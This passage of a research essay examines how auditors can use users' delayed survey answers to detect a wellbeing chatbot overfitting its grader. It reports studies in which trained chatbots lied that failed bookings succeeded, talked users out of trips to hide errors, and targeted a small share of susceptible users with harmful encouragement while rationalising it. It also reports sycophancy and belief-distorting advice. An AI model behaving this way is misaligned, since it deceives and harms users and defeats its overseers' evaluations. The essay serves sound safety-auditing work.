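Without this context, the grader scores answers to some users too high, but it does so at every checkpoint, so the gap widens only if the mix of users changes. Suppose 10% of the reference checkpoint's users and, by chance, 30% of C's are highly vulnerable, and the rest have low vulnerability. With the health scores in the table, the average score that accounts for users' circumstances falls from 5.16 to 4.68, while a grader without profiles still gives about 5.1. If endorsement also fell by 0.48 points, or 0.30 SD, that would explain most of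 C's remaining shortfall without any change in the chatbot's answers.

An exception arises if training pushes the policy towards confident, specific advice that suits the average user and harms the rest. The missing context then does more damage at later checkpoints, even with the same users. Auditors should count that as overfitting, because the policy's scores benefit from the grader not seeing that context.

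The mix of users can determine whether a change looks good or bad. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, used logs from an LLM health coach to estimate the effect of always using a tool, such as web search, instead of never using one. Estimated satisfaction rose by 0.53 SD for users who knew a lot about health but had little confidence in themselves, and fell by 1.44 SD for users who knew little but were confident. The pilot had only seven users, so these figures merely illustrate the problem.

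To check for a changed mix of users, the auditors sort users by topic and circumstances, calculate the gap within each group, and average those gaps, weighting each group by its share of users at the reference checkpoint. If the gap no longer widens, the changed mix caused the widening. The auditors should take the topic from the user's first message and the circumstances from a questionnaire given before the conversation, because the policy influences later messages. For example, a chatbot that has become warmer may lead users to talk more about family troubles.

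### Survey answers that change for other reasons

The gap can also widen because users' rating scales have a maximum. If many users already give ratings at or near the top, the grader's score can keep rising when their endorsement ratings no longer can. In Ozolcer and Bae's pilot, ratings of the early replies already averaged 4.36 out of 5, which leaves little room to register an improvement.

This *ceiling effect* is small in the worked example. Endorsement averages about 5, and if C's users had been as satisfied as the calibration curve predicts, the ceiling would have hidden about 0.06 SD of their gain. It matters more for a chatbot that people already like. If true endorsement rose by a full SD, from 4.8 to 6.4, the survey would show only about four-fifths of the rise. A large share of users giving the top answer is a warning sign, and auditors can respond by adding levels at the top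 of the scale or comparing how many users give low answers.

Life events are a problem mainly when auditors replace the endorsement question with a wellbeing report. Surveying all the groups in the same weeks keeps exams or a bleak January from affecting one checkpoint more than another. The expected shortfall would still be large, because a single conversation has little influence on how someone's life is going. If grader scores correlated with wellbeing reports at 0.1, imprecision alone would produce a gap of 1.08 at C, so the observed gap of 1.10 would be almost exactly what a harmless policy should produce.

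A bad month may also affect what people say about a conversation. The auditors can check for this by adding a wellbeing question after the endorsement question. If wellbeing is the same across checkpoints but endorsement isn't, life events probably don't explain the difference. But the auditors shouldn't adjust endorsement for wellbeing, because the conversation may have affected both.

Memory can also widen the gap, more subtly, because users judge what they remember of a conversation, while the grader judges all of it. Daniel Kahneman's studies of pain showed how much a remembered experience can differ from the full one. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues had volunteers hold one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while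 the water became slightly warmer. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and then added more. Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) found something similar, which psychologists call the *peak-end effect*, in patients who had a colonoscopy. The patients' later ratings depended on the worst moment and the last few minutes, and hardly at all on how long the procedure took.

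The effect could plausibly widen the gap, although a conversation about a loan differs from a colonoscopy, and judging whether advice was good involves more than recalling how it felt. Training often makes replies longer, and in one of Wang and colleagues' combinations they grew from 218 to 847 tokens (word fragments). Suppose a later checkpoint gives the woman a careful explanation of her options halfway through the conversation, then ends it as abruptly as before. The explanation raises the grader's score, and she uses it at the time, but two weeks later she mostly remembers the ending.

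Ordinary forgetting is less of a problem because every user waits equally long. It makes users' answers noisier and lowers their correlation with the grader's scores, but the auditors use that lower correlation to calculate the expected shortfall. Forgetting would widen the gap beyond that shortfall only if conversations with later checkpoints were less memorable.

Auditors can test both effects by showing a random half of each checkpoint's users their transcript before asking the question. If C's shortfall is much smaller in that half, memory explains part of it. Rereading a flattering reply may renew its appeal, though, so the main result should still come from the users who weren't shown their transcript.

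### Advice that takes time to pay off

Some good advice is still unwelcome after two weeks. Suppose C has learned to ask the woman why she always says yes to her brother. When she is surveyed on day 14, he isn't speaking to her, and she wishes she had never opened the app. By spring he has sought help for his gambling, and she considers the conversation a turning point. The grader was right to score the conversation highly, but the survey came too early to record her change of mind.

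A mild example comes from the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, in which wellbeing dipped briefly after personal conversations. An audit after two days might have recorded a gap that would not have appeared after a longer delay.

One check is to survey the same users again, perhaps after three months. If C's endorsement rises to what the calibration curve predicts, the first survey was too early. Comparing each user's two answers reduces the number of users needed. If the answers correlate at 0.7, about 65 users per checkpoint who complete both surveys are enough to detect a recovery of 0.38 SD. A simpler check is to ask users on day 14 whether they know yet how things turned out. If the shortfall appears only among those who don't, that is a reason to wait before judging C, although those users may differ from the rest in other ways.

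Waiting can also mislead in the opposite direction. In the breakup trial, the chatbot group's lead shrank between one week and five weeks because the control group recovered too. The auditors should fix the date of the second survey before they see the first results, so that a developer with a disappointing checkpoint can't keep postponing the survey in the hope that benefits will appear later.

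## When can training go wrong without the gap widening?

The gap stays narrow whenever users' later answers rise along with the grader's score, even if the users are worse off. The chatbot may have changed what they believe or value, or they may never find out how its advice turned out. The harm may also fall on too few people to noticeably change the average, or the people with regrets may not answer the survey. Missing these harms is more dangerous than the false alarms in the previous section, because a developer who sees no widening will keep training.

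### The chatbot changes the person who answers

Suppose a late checkpoint tells the woman that her brother is a narcissist who has exploited her since childhood. She stops taking his calls. Two weeks later she still believes it and gives the conversation a 7, although the idea of cutting him off would have appalled her before. A grader that overrates firm support also gives the conversation a high score. The two scores agree, but they don't show whether the chatbot helped her or just persuaded her.

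*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses such cases with a model in which an AI system can change the standards by which a person judges it. In the main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, and by his present standards seeing one is worth −100. But seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and by his new standards each further one is worth +100. If each step is scored by the standards Bob holds at that moment, three steps total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so converting him has a positive total from the third step. If every step is scored by the standards he ends up with, the total is positive after one step, because his original objection no longer counts.

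Delayed endorsement also judges a conversation by the standards the user ends up with. Carroll and colleagues describe this as "carte blanche" for influence when it is the training objective. An audit kept separate from training doesn't reward the policy for influencing users, but it can't expose influence that the grader already rewards. In the worked example, suppose C had persuaded a fifth of its users to think more highly of its advice, raising their answers by 2 points. C's average endorsement would be 5.36 instead of 4.96, and the unexplained shortfall would shrink from 0.38 to 0.13 SD. With 118 respondents per checkpoint, the auditors could not distinguish a shortfall that small from zero.

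Real users seem to approve of conversations that may distort their judgment. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for three kinds of "disempowerment potential". A chatbot can confirm a user's unfounded belief (her brother is a narcissist), make a moral judgment for her (he doesn't deserve her help), or take over a personal action (writing the message that ends contact). Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common severe kind, and it appeared in only 0.076% of conversations. But about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, which are common topics for wellbeing chatbots, had moderate or severe potential of some kind.

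Sharma and colleagues classified a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds, interactions with moderate or severe potential got an above-average share of thumbs up. So did interactions in which users had adopted false beliefs. In the December sample, some users with such beliefs had acted on them, for example by ending relationships or filing documents, and most showed continued belief rather than regret.

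Approval was well below average where users had taken actions that didn't fit their values. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and then told it "it wasn't me". Approval was low partly by definition, because the researchers identified these cases by users' expressions of regret. Still, the contrast suggests that users' ratings reflect only the mistakes they recognise.

These ratings came from users who chose to give them, not from a later survey, and the regret appeared in the same conversation as the advice. *When AI Colludes*, a commentary by the psychiatrist Tahseen, concludes only that users sometimes reward potentially distorting conversations, not that the conversations demonstrably misled them.

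A grader may also fail to detect the problem. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test prompts that invited disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to choose among the answers. Choosing from more answers barely changed the share of disempowering replies. That reward model was not a wellbeing grader, and the classifier that labelled the replies was noisy. But if a wellbeing grader also neither favours nor penalises disempowering replies, they can persist through training without affecting its scores.

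### Checking an endorsement against other views

The best available remedy is to record users' views before the chatbot can change them. Before the conversation, the auditors ask the woman what a good result would be, and she might write "say no without losing him". On day 14 they ask the usual endorsement question and how far the conversation brought her towards that result. If C's users endorse their conversations as much as before but achieve less of what they originally wanted, the auditors should find out why.

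They can also ask about the subject itself on both dates, for example how much she trusts her brother and how certain she is. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues recommend tracking a person's certainty and willingness to consider counterevidence in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a proposal for testing chatbots' effects on mental health. Opinions also change without a chatbot, so the comparison needs a randomly chosen group that has no conversation until after the second survey. Carroll and colleagues similarly define influence as the difference between how a person's standards develop and how they would have developed if the system had done nothing.

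This comparison can show that a user was influenced, but not whether the influence was good. The numbers in Bob's example would also fit someone who hates exercise until an app gets him running, and most people would welcome that change. The auditors also can't simply trust the user's original view. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that follows its user's initial preferences and so encourages his existing unhealthy thought patterns.

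Their own proposal is to accept influence only if the result is at least as good as having no AI system by every set of standards the person could come to hold. An audit can apply a weak version by counting a conversation as a clear success only when the person's earlier and later views both favour it. Both versions are too cautious. In Bob's case the full rule permits nothing except leaving him alone, and a strict audit would fail much good therapy.

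Outside observers can provide another view. According to Tahseen, psychiatrists routinely check patients' accounts against their own observations and relatives' reports. For example, a patient who faces detention may play down symptoms, and one who wants a controlled drug may exaggerate them. With users' consent, the auditors could have clinicians interview a small sample of users from each checkpoint, or put a few questions to someone each user names.

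Both options have serious limits. The person who knows most about the loan is the brother, who has his own reasons to dislike the advice. Users who have withdrawn from everyone may have nobody to name, and withdrawal is one of the harms that Morrin and colleagues describe. Clinicians also disagree with one another, as the experts on the ImpactBench panel did. Tahseen proposes involving clinicians in training data and safety testing, but acknowledges that nobody has shown this makes systems safer. Tahseen also wants external audits and a say for people who have lived with mental illness.

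Some may object that consulting relatives and clinicians is paternalistic. If an adult has had months to reflect and still says a conversation was good for her, it is hard to see who could rightly overrule her. Families often disapprove of a divorce or a loss of faith that the person never regrets, and an audit that sided with the family would replace the grader's bias with the family's.

But the audit judges a checkpoint, not the user, and nobody tells her that she is wrong or asks her to call her brother. Her endorsement settles whether she is content with what happened to her, but further training would apply the same influence to thousands of people who have not accepted it and might object if they knew about it in advance. Relying only on her later view is not neutral either, since Carroll and colleagues show that any choice among a person's changing standards is a value judgment.

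The reply is convincing when users come to believe something factually false, such as a chatbot's claim that the brother has a criminal record. It is much weaker when only their values have changed, because a developer who trains away advice that users stand by is deciding how future users should live. In those cases, the auditors should report the disagreement without treating the outside view as correct.

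### Users who never learn the outcome

A user can judge advice only by the consequences she sees, and outside experiments like *RLHS*, nobody shows her the others. If the chatbot wrongly told the woman with the brother that she was legally liable for his debts, she may pay them and still be grateful for the warning.

Training can favour advice whose faults stay hidden. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and only the chatbot could see the error. Admitting the error brought poor ratings, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

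The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones from the training data. This stopped the lie, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A traveller with a false booking finds out at the airport, but a user who was talked out of a trip may be grateful for the advice and still endorse it in a survey months later.

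The natural remedy is an *outcome-informed question*. On day 14, the auditors ask the user the usual question, then tell her what they have verified, such as "the booking failed before the chatbot advised you against the trip", and ask again. The difference between her two answers shows how much her approval depended on not knowing these facts. The usual question has to come first because she can't give an uninformed answer after the disclosure.

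For personal advice, the auditors can usually check only part of a conversation, such as statements about law, medicine or benefits. A list of errors puts pressure on users to lower their rating, so the auditors should report confirmed facts as well as mistakes and use the same procedure at every checkpoint. They also need a plan for users who learn something alarming. For example, telling a user that she has paid debts she didn't owe could be kind, but she will need help as well as a survey.

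Behavioural outcomes don't depend on the user's opinion. The auditors can check whether a booking exists or, with consent, whether someone kept a medical appointment. Morrin and colleagues suggest looking at sleep and at what people do after a conversation, because two users can write similar things in very different states of mind.

Behaviour such as return visits to the chatbot still needs interpretation. Xiu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found in *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* that unhelpful replies from an older kind of voice assistant made people slower to use it again, so coming back can be a sign of satisfaction. But Morrin and colleagues list compulsive use among the harms of chatbots. A rise in return visits at checkpoint C could reflect satisfaction or compulsive use, and the auditors shouldn't count it as a benefit without knowing what else changed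 in those users' lives.

### Harm that disappears in the average

A policy can treat nearly everyone well and still harm a few people badly. In another of their settings, Williams and colleagues simulated people who told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drug use. Most rated sound advice highly, but a small share were gullible or overdependent and rated encouragement to give in highly. Even when only 2% of users were in this group, the trained chatbot learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving the others appropriate advice.

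Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the change when 2% of users were susceptible, because the trained model scored no differently from the original. Reading the model's reasoning would not have been a reliable check either. When the researchers let a similar model reason privately before replying, it almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing.

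An average of survey answers would do little better. Suppose a later checkpoint harms 2% of users so badly that their answers drop from 4.8 to 1, while everyone else's stay the same. The average falls by 0.076 points, or just under 0.05 SD, and detecting that would take about 7,000 respondents per checkpoint. A slight improvement for the other 98% would cancel out the fall.

Auditors can look at the worst tenth of cases instead of the average. With 118 respondents, that means 12 conversations, few enough that someone can read them all in full and call the users. To compare checkpoints, auditors can count how many users give the lowest answer, a 1. If 3% of users do so at the reference checkpoint, the same harm raises the share to 5%, and detecting that increase takes about 1,500 respondents per checkpoint. This is still a large survey, but it is less than a quarter of the size needed to detect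 the harm using the average.

The worst tenth contains only unhappy respondents. The susceptible users in the simulation rewarded the harmful advice, so if their approval lasted two weeks, they would be among the most satisfied. The auditors must therefore select such users by their circumstances rather than their answers. They could use a questionnaire before the conversation to identify users who are isolated or in crisis, then survey 400 of them per checkpoint, enough to detect a fall of 0.2 SD within that group. If 2% of users qualify, the auditors have to screen about 20,000 people per checkpoint.

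Auditors can also check the policy without respondents by sending it the same message with different details about the user and comparing the replies. Williams and colleagues illustrated their result this way, with two users who differed only in how easily others could influence them. The test works only if the auditors guess which detail matters, and the trained models could identify susceptible users even when nothing explicitly said they were gullible. The messages should also resemble those in training, because that is where the policy learned its behaviour. Someone must still recognise harm in the replies, and model judges in the experiments often missed subtle harm.

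These 2024 results come from models with 8 to 27 billion parameters and simulated users whose feedback the researchers had designed to be exploitable. Later evidence from real products partly supports them. Tahseen recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after changes to training and feedback had made the model sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential was more common among users who were vulnerable or strongly attached to the chatbot. Neither finding shows that a commercial chatbot has learned to single out susceptible people, since vulnerable users may simply ask for more validation.

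Developers of safety tests have also begun to vary the simulated user. Morrin and colleagues describe SIM-VAIL, which combines five psychiatric vulnerabilities with six aims, such as seeking confirmation of a belief, and tracks risk over conversations of up to ten turns. They point out that real spirals can last for hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks, so a short test that finds no problems is only mildly reassuring.

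### People with regrets who don't answer

Suppose the auditors invite 1,000 people who talked to C, and a third of them regret the conversation. Only 10% of those who regret it answer, compared with 40% of the rest. The auditors receive 33 answers that report regret and 267 that don't, so they measure a regret rate of 11% when the true rate is 33%.

Even if the survey has the same bias at every checkpoint, it hides part of the change between them. Suppose 20% of the reference checkpoint's users had regrets, and users with and without regrets answered at the same rates as C's. The survey would show 6% with regrets. The true rise from the reference to C would be 13 percentage points, but the auditors would see only 5. Endorsement would therefore fall less in the survey than in reality, and the gap would widen less than it should.

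The response rates in this example are invented, but unhappy users are plausibly harder to reach. Xiu and colleagues examined about 14,000 users of the voice assistant, adjusting for device, type of request and earlier activity. An unhelpful reply lowered the chance that a user had returned. The drop peaked at 3.2 percentage points after about a day and faded within about a week. The effect was small, and returning to an assistant differs from answering a survey. Someone who regrets a family rift might stay away longer than someone whose request for the weather was misheard.

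*Weighting* tries to correct the bias by making each answer also represent similar people who didn't reply. The auditors group users by something they know about everyone they invited, such as whether the person stopped using the chatbot, and weight each answer by 1 divided by its group's response rate. The table adds this information to the example.

| | Invited | Actually have regrets | Answer the survey | Report regret |
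|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped using the chatbot | 400 | 240 | 88 | 24 (27%) |
| Kept using it | 600 | 93 | 212 | 9 (4%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 333 | 300 | 33 (11%) |

Each answer from someone who stopped counts for about 4.5 people, and each answer from someone who continued counts for 2.8. The weighted regret rate is 0.4 × 27% + 0.6 × 4%, or about 13%, still far below 33%. Weighting removes the bias only if people with and without regrets answer at the same rate within each group, and here they don't. Better information about users would help, but the auditors can't tell from the answers alone whether they have enough of it.

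Weights also become unstable when few people in a group respond. At a response rate of 1%, each answer counts a hundred times, even if it reflects one person's bad mood. Xiu and colleagues, who used weights of this kind to compare users with helpful and unhelpful replies, avoided extreme weights by focusing on users who could easily have been in either group. In a survey with low response rates, the same approach would give little weight to people who hardly ever answer, and those are the people the auditors are worried about.

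*Worst-case bounds* require no assumption about who replies. The true rate must lie between 3%, if none of the 700 users who didn't reply has regrets, and 73%, if all of them do. That range is too wide for the auditors to tell whether C is better or worse than the reference checkpoint. Reporting it is useful mainly because it keeps readers from treating 11% as a finding.

The most effective way to narrow the range is to follow up with a random sample of the people who didn't answer. Suppose the auditors pick 100 of the 700, phone them, offer to pay for their time, and reach 80, of whom 34 have regrets. The share of the 700 with regrets is then between 34% and 54%, depending on the 20 they couldn't reach. The overall rate is between 27% and 41%, with a further margin of about 7 points for sampling error.

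Enrolling users before the conversation would leave fewer nonrespondents to follow up. Luettgau and colleagues got second-survey answers from about 95% of their participants, but people who join a study may differ from those who open a chatbot late at night in distress.

Some of the worst-affected users still can't be reached because they are in hospital or have died. To cover these cases, Morrin and colleagues propose asking users for permission to link their transcripts to health records, which can show admissions, changes in medication and self-harm. Users who consent at enrolment stay in the data even if they later stop responding. The researchers want strict limits on access because the linked records would combine users' private conversations with their medical histories. Serious events are rare, so an audit of a few hundred people could investigate each one but could not compare their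 rates across checkpoints.

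## Can later reports arrive in time to change a training run?

Later reports can change a training run, but only if the developer pauses for them or accepts that some finished training may have to be discarded. A user's answer on day 14 is about the checkpoint she talked to. If training has continued since then, the current policy may have learned behaviors that no respondent has encountered. The developer can wait for answers at chosen checkpoints, wait only once before release, or try to predict the answers from earlier signals.

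### The cost of waiting

Suppose a run takes 30 days, and the developer saves checkpoints A, B and C on days 10, 20 and 30. Each survey takes three weeks: a few days to find users, the 14-day delay, and a few days for late replies.

| Arrangement | Day the audit ends if all is well | Training lost if A was the last good checkpoint | Completed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause for a survey at A, B and C | 93 | 10 days | 708 |
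| Survey all three together after training | 51 | 20 days | 472 |
| Survey only C before release | 51 | 30 days, or 20 after a further survey of A and B | 236 |

The last column assumes 118 respondents per group, enough to detect a change of 0.40 in the gap. Pausing requires the most answers because users in different weeks aren't comparable, so each survey needs its own group of users on the reference checkpoint. Surveying A without pausing would help in a run lasting several months, but in this run the answers would arrive on day 31, after training had ended.

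A three-week wait is not unusual for a technology company. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Typical product experiments at these companies last between three days and three months. The paper warns that many long experiments test a product that keeps changing, so the result describes a sequence of versions. Auditors can avoid this by keeping each user on the same saved checkpoint until she has answered.

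Auditing only before release is cheapest, but the developer learns of any overfitting after paying for the whole run, when it wants to ship the result.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that went ahead on early signals. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

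Before the launch, automated evaluations generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an *A/B test*, a randomized comparison of two versions of a product, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no sycophancy evaluation that could have confirmed this. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

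OpenAI finished rolling out its GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen enough evidence of a problem to change the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on the company's community forum, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

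The checks OpenAI lists include thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, but not a survey of users days or weeks later. Nobody knows how users would have answered one, and some might still have endorsed the flattering responses. Results from a two-week survey that began at launch would have arrived around 9 May, long after the rollback. A survey could have prevented the release only if OpenAI had delayed the launch to wait for the results.

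OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches based on qualitative doubts or proxy measurements, even when A/B tests look good. The same rule would suit an audit. If experienced testers are uneasy about a checkpoint that users rate highly, the developer has good reason to wait for users' later reports.

### Predicting the later answer

Economists often face the same delay. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early outcomes into a prediction of a later one:

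surrogate index = expected later outcome, given a person's early outcomes and background

Researchers estimate the relationship between early and later outcomes from older data that include both. They then calculate the index for everyone in a new experiment and compare its average between the treatment and control groups.

In an audit, the early outcomes could be the user's rating at the end of the conversation and her answer to the endorsement question on day 2. Suppose data from earlier checkpoints give this formula, with everything in SDs:

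predicted endorsement on day 14 = 0.5 × day-2 answer + 0.1 × end-of-chat rating

If a new checkpoint raises day-2 answers by 0.2 and end-of-chat ratings by 0.5, the predicted gain is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.15 SD. The auditors have this prediction within days of the conversations.

The prediction is valid under three assumptions. The first is that the comparison between groups is fair, which random assignment ensures. The second is *Prentice's criterion*, which requires that among people with the same early outcomes and background, the later outcome does not depend on which treatment they received. Users with the same day-2 answer and rating should therefore give the same day-14 answer, on average, whichever checkpoint they talked to. The third is *comparability*, which *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) describes as the underlying relationship between short-term and long-term outcomes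 being the same in the old data and the new.

Athey and colleagues tested their method on a job-training programme in California. They set aside the long-term results for one site, Riverside, and used three other sites to learn how employment, earnings and welfare receipt in the first six quarters related to employment over nine years. The predicted effect for Riverside was close to the effect measured from the long-term results, and its standard errors were 35% smaller.

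Businesses have also had some success predicting long-term outcomes from early data. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports that, after the first month, estimates based on a surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), Netflix used an index after two weeks to identify changes worth launching. Of the changes the index favoured, 79% also looked worth launching after two months, but it missed 35% of all the changes that looked worth launching at that point.

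Sigerson and colleagues found broad agreement among experts that an elaborate index often does little better than the short-term version of the outcome itself. That would make the day-2 endorsement question the first choice for an audit. Most of the experts also thought that effects rarely change sign over time, but they named exceptions, including changes to signals of content quality. Such changes seem close to training a chatbot to flatter more or less. Facebook switched off some of its quality signals, including its penalty for clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

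### When a good sign predicts a bad outcome

A classic warning about surrogate measures comes from medicine. People who have had a heart attack often have premature heartbeats, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, doctors had drugs that suppressed these beats, but according to *Preliminary report* (1989), nobody knew whether they reduced the risk of death.

The *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (CAST) tried to answer that question. The investigators first gave patients the drugs and checked whether the premature beats subsided. Only patients who responded were then randomized to a drug or placebo, so the surrogate had already improved in all of them. Journal Watch gives the final figures for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. Over an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on these drugs died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%).

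Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment improves a surrogate associated with better outcomes but makes the outcome itself worse. Prentice's criterion failed because the drugs affected survival in some way that the count of premature beats didn't capture. Pratt and Moye report in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* that deaths from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, were 3.6 times as common in the treated groups at the interim analysis.

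A chatbot could produce the same pattern. Suppose a checkpoint tells the woman with the brother that she has been a saint and owes him nothing. On day 2 she feels vindicated and gives a 7. At earlier checkpoints, a 7 on day 2 was usually followed by a high answer on day 14. But the message has led her to write her brother something unforgivable, and by day 14 her mother isn't speaking to her either.

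### Why optimization breaks the predictor

A predictor that worked on earlier checkpoints can fail on a later one because training changes why users give good early answers. Sigerson and colleagues describe "metric gaming" at online platforms. A team finds that engagement on day 7 predicts engagement on day 60, then raises the day-7 figure by sending a notification every seven days. The old correlation came from people who liked the product, and the notification doesn't make anyone like it more. Similarly, if users who came back the next day used to give high endorsements, a policy that ends every conversation with "tell me tomorrow how it went" will raise the predicted endorsement even if its advice doesn't improve.

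This can happen even if the policy isn't trained against the predictor. If the grader overrates cheerful last messages, and cheerful last messages also lift day-2 answers, training against the grader alone will raise both the grader's score and the day-2 answers. Using the grader's score as one of the early signals is worse, because the predicted endorsement would then rise automatically with the score and hide the gap the audit is meant to detect.

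Even without gaming, the old correlation may not reflect cause and effect. Suppose day-2 and day-14 answers correlate at 0.5 only because some people rate everything generously. A checkpoint that temporarily cheers people up and raises day-2 answers by 0.4 SD would have a predicted day-14 gain of 0.2 SD when the true gain is zero. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), ignoring such shared causes makes predictions overstate long-term effects and can hide that a change raises engagement now but lowers retention later.

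These errors are easy to overlook because the predictions look precise. With 118 respondents per checkpoint, the interval around a measured change in day-14 endorsement is about ±0.26 SD. If the predictions have a correlation of 0.4 with endorsement, they vary only 0.4 times as much as endorsement does, so the interval around a predicted change is about ±0.10 SD. This narrower interval accounts for chance differences between respondents, but not for the possibility that the prediction formula no longer applies.

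Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is "no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment", even for checking a surrogate. A developer could still use predictions to decide when to pause. A fall in day-2 answers is worth investigating immediately, although it may be temporary, but the release should still wait for day 14 if they rise.

### Simulating the outcome

*Hindsight simulation* removes the wait for later reports by simulating what happens after a conversation. In *RLHS*, a simulated customer talks to a shopping chatbot and chooses a product. A language model acting as a "world model" then generates the outcome, such as whether the television turns out to have 8K resolution. An evaluator reads two conversations with their outcomes and says which conversation was better.

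The method depends on keeping the chatbot's words out of the world model's prompt. Under immediate feedback, the chatbot could earn better ratings by exaggerating. With its words excluded, the world model may still be inaccurate, but exaggeration can't improve the outcomes it generates.

The experiments give this argument some support. When a Llama-2-7B chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes instead of a model ten times larger, the simulations were less accurate, but training still ended with positive utility (0.12, compared with 0.18 for the larger model and −0.71 for immediate feedback).

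The paper also proves a bound on how much a limited period of hindsight can miss. If each day counts γ times as much as the day before, stopping after N days can change the comparison between two policies by at most γ^(N+1) times the largest possible difference. For N = 14, that is 21% when γ = 0.9 and 86% when γ = 0.99. So if the effects of the advice last for months, the bound gives little assurance that two weeks of hindsight, real or simulated, is enough.

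The argument covers the chatbot's claims but not its recommendations. Suppose the world model overestimates how often firm messages to relatives go well. A policy trained on its simulated outcomes will learn to recommend firm messages without exaggerating anything, exploiting the simulator's errors as it could a grader's. In the shopping experiment, the researchers knew what each television could do. They have no such information about the brother, so the world model has to simulate him from the woman's description, which the chatbot may have influenced during the conversation.

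The paper acknowledges that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of events, and that people can value the same outcome differently. It also shows that limited hindsight can reward a chatbot for withholding information, as with the cheaper dishwasher.

The evaluator is another weak point because it still reads the conversation, and a small experiment suggests that its judgment can depend heavily on the ending. Llama-3.1-70B compared complete transcripts in which a user gave a writing task and then scolded the model, and chose which experience had been better to go through. Among 13-turn versions that differed only in the last four turns, those ending in apology and praise had an average preference score of 0.999, compared with 0.082 for those ending in more scolding. Swapping the order of the two transcripts changed the model's choice in about a third of all comparisons.

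When the experimenter varied the user's last messages and the model's last replies separately, the user's messages had more effect on Llama than the replies did, but the reverse was true for two other judges, from the Gemma and Qwen families. A policy in training controls the replies, so it could learn to improve its last few lines and leave the advice as it was. The experiment used only three base conversations, none of them about personal advice. Human memory also favours endings, so a judge that does the same might even predict users' later answers quite well, but it would share their bias instead of correcting it.

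### When to stop

If enough later answers arrive during training, the developer needs a rule for acting on them. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simple one for companies that rent out computing power for training. The rule is to stop a run when its score on an independent evaluation has fallen twice in a row, and to keep the best checkpoint.

Zhang and colleagues tested the stopping rule in a simulator where 60% of the reinforcement-learning runs peaked and then declined, while the rest kept improving. The rule caught 99.3% of the declining runs and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. Stopping every run at a fixed point would have ended 64.5% of the healthy runs early. When they made the evaluation much noisier, the rule caught 69.6% of the declining runs and wrongly stopped 14.0% of the healthy ones.

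All these runs followed synthetic curves, and Zhang and colleagues say the main missing step is testing on real training records. A user survey would probably be closer to their noisiest setting, where the noise was about 0.6 times the average decline. With 118 respondents, the standard error of a checkpoint's average endorsement is 0.09 SD, which is also about 0.6 times the 0.15 SD fall from B to C in the worked example.

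The simulator also left out runs that level off, which was the usual result in Wang and colleagues' experiments with gold models. If three checkpoints are equally good, their survey averages will fall twice in a row one time in six by chance. With four checkpoints, the chance of two consecutive falls is 29%. Stopping a run that has levelled off loses little, but the developer shouldn't report the levelling off as harm.

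EvalStop monitors the quality score rather than the gap. Auditors should likewise test endorsement itself, or the part of the shortfall that imprecision can't explain, because repeatedly testing the raw gap between grader scores and endorsement would eventually trigger an alarm in almost any successful run.

Repeated testing causes false alarms for those measures too. Suppose the auditors look at C's answers after each fifth of the respondents and would stop training if any look gives a p-value below 5%. If C is no worse than the reference checkpoint, the chance of a false alarm is about 14%, because each look adds another opportunity for one. A *sequential correction* lowers the threshold to compensate. With five equally spaced looks, requiring a p-value below about 1.6% each time brings the overall risk back to 5%. The survey must then be about 23% larger, with 145 respondents instead of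 118.

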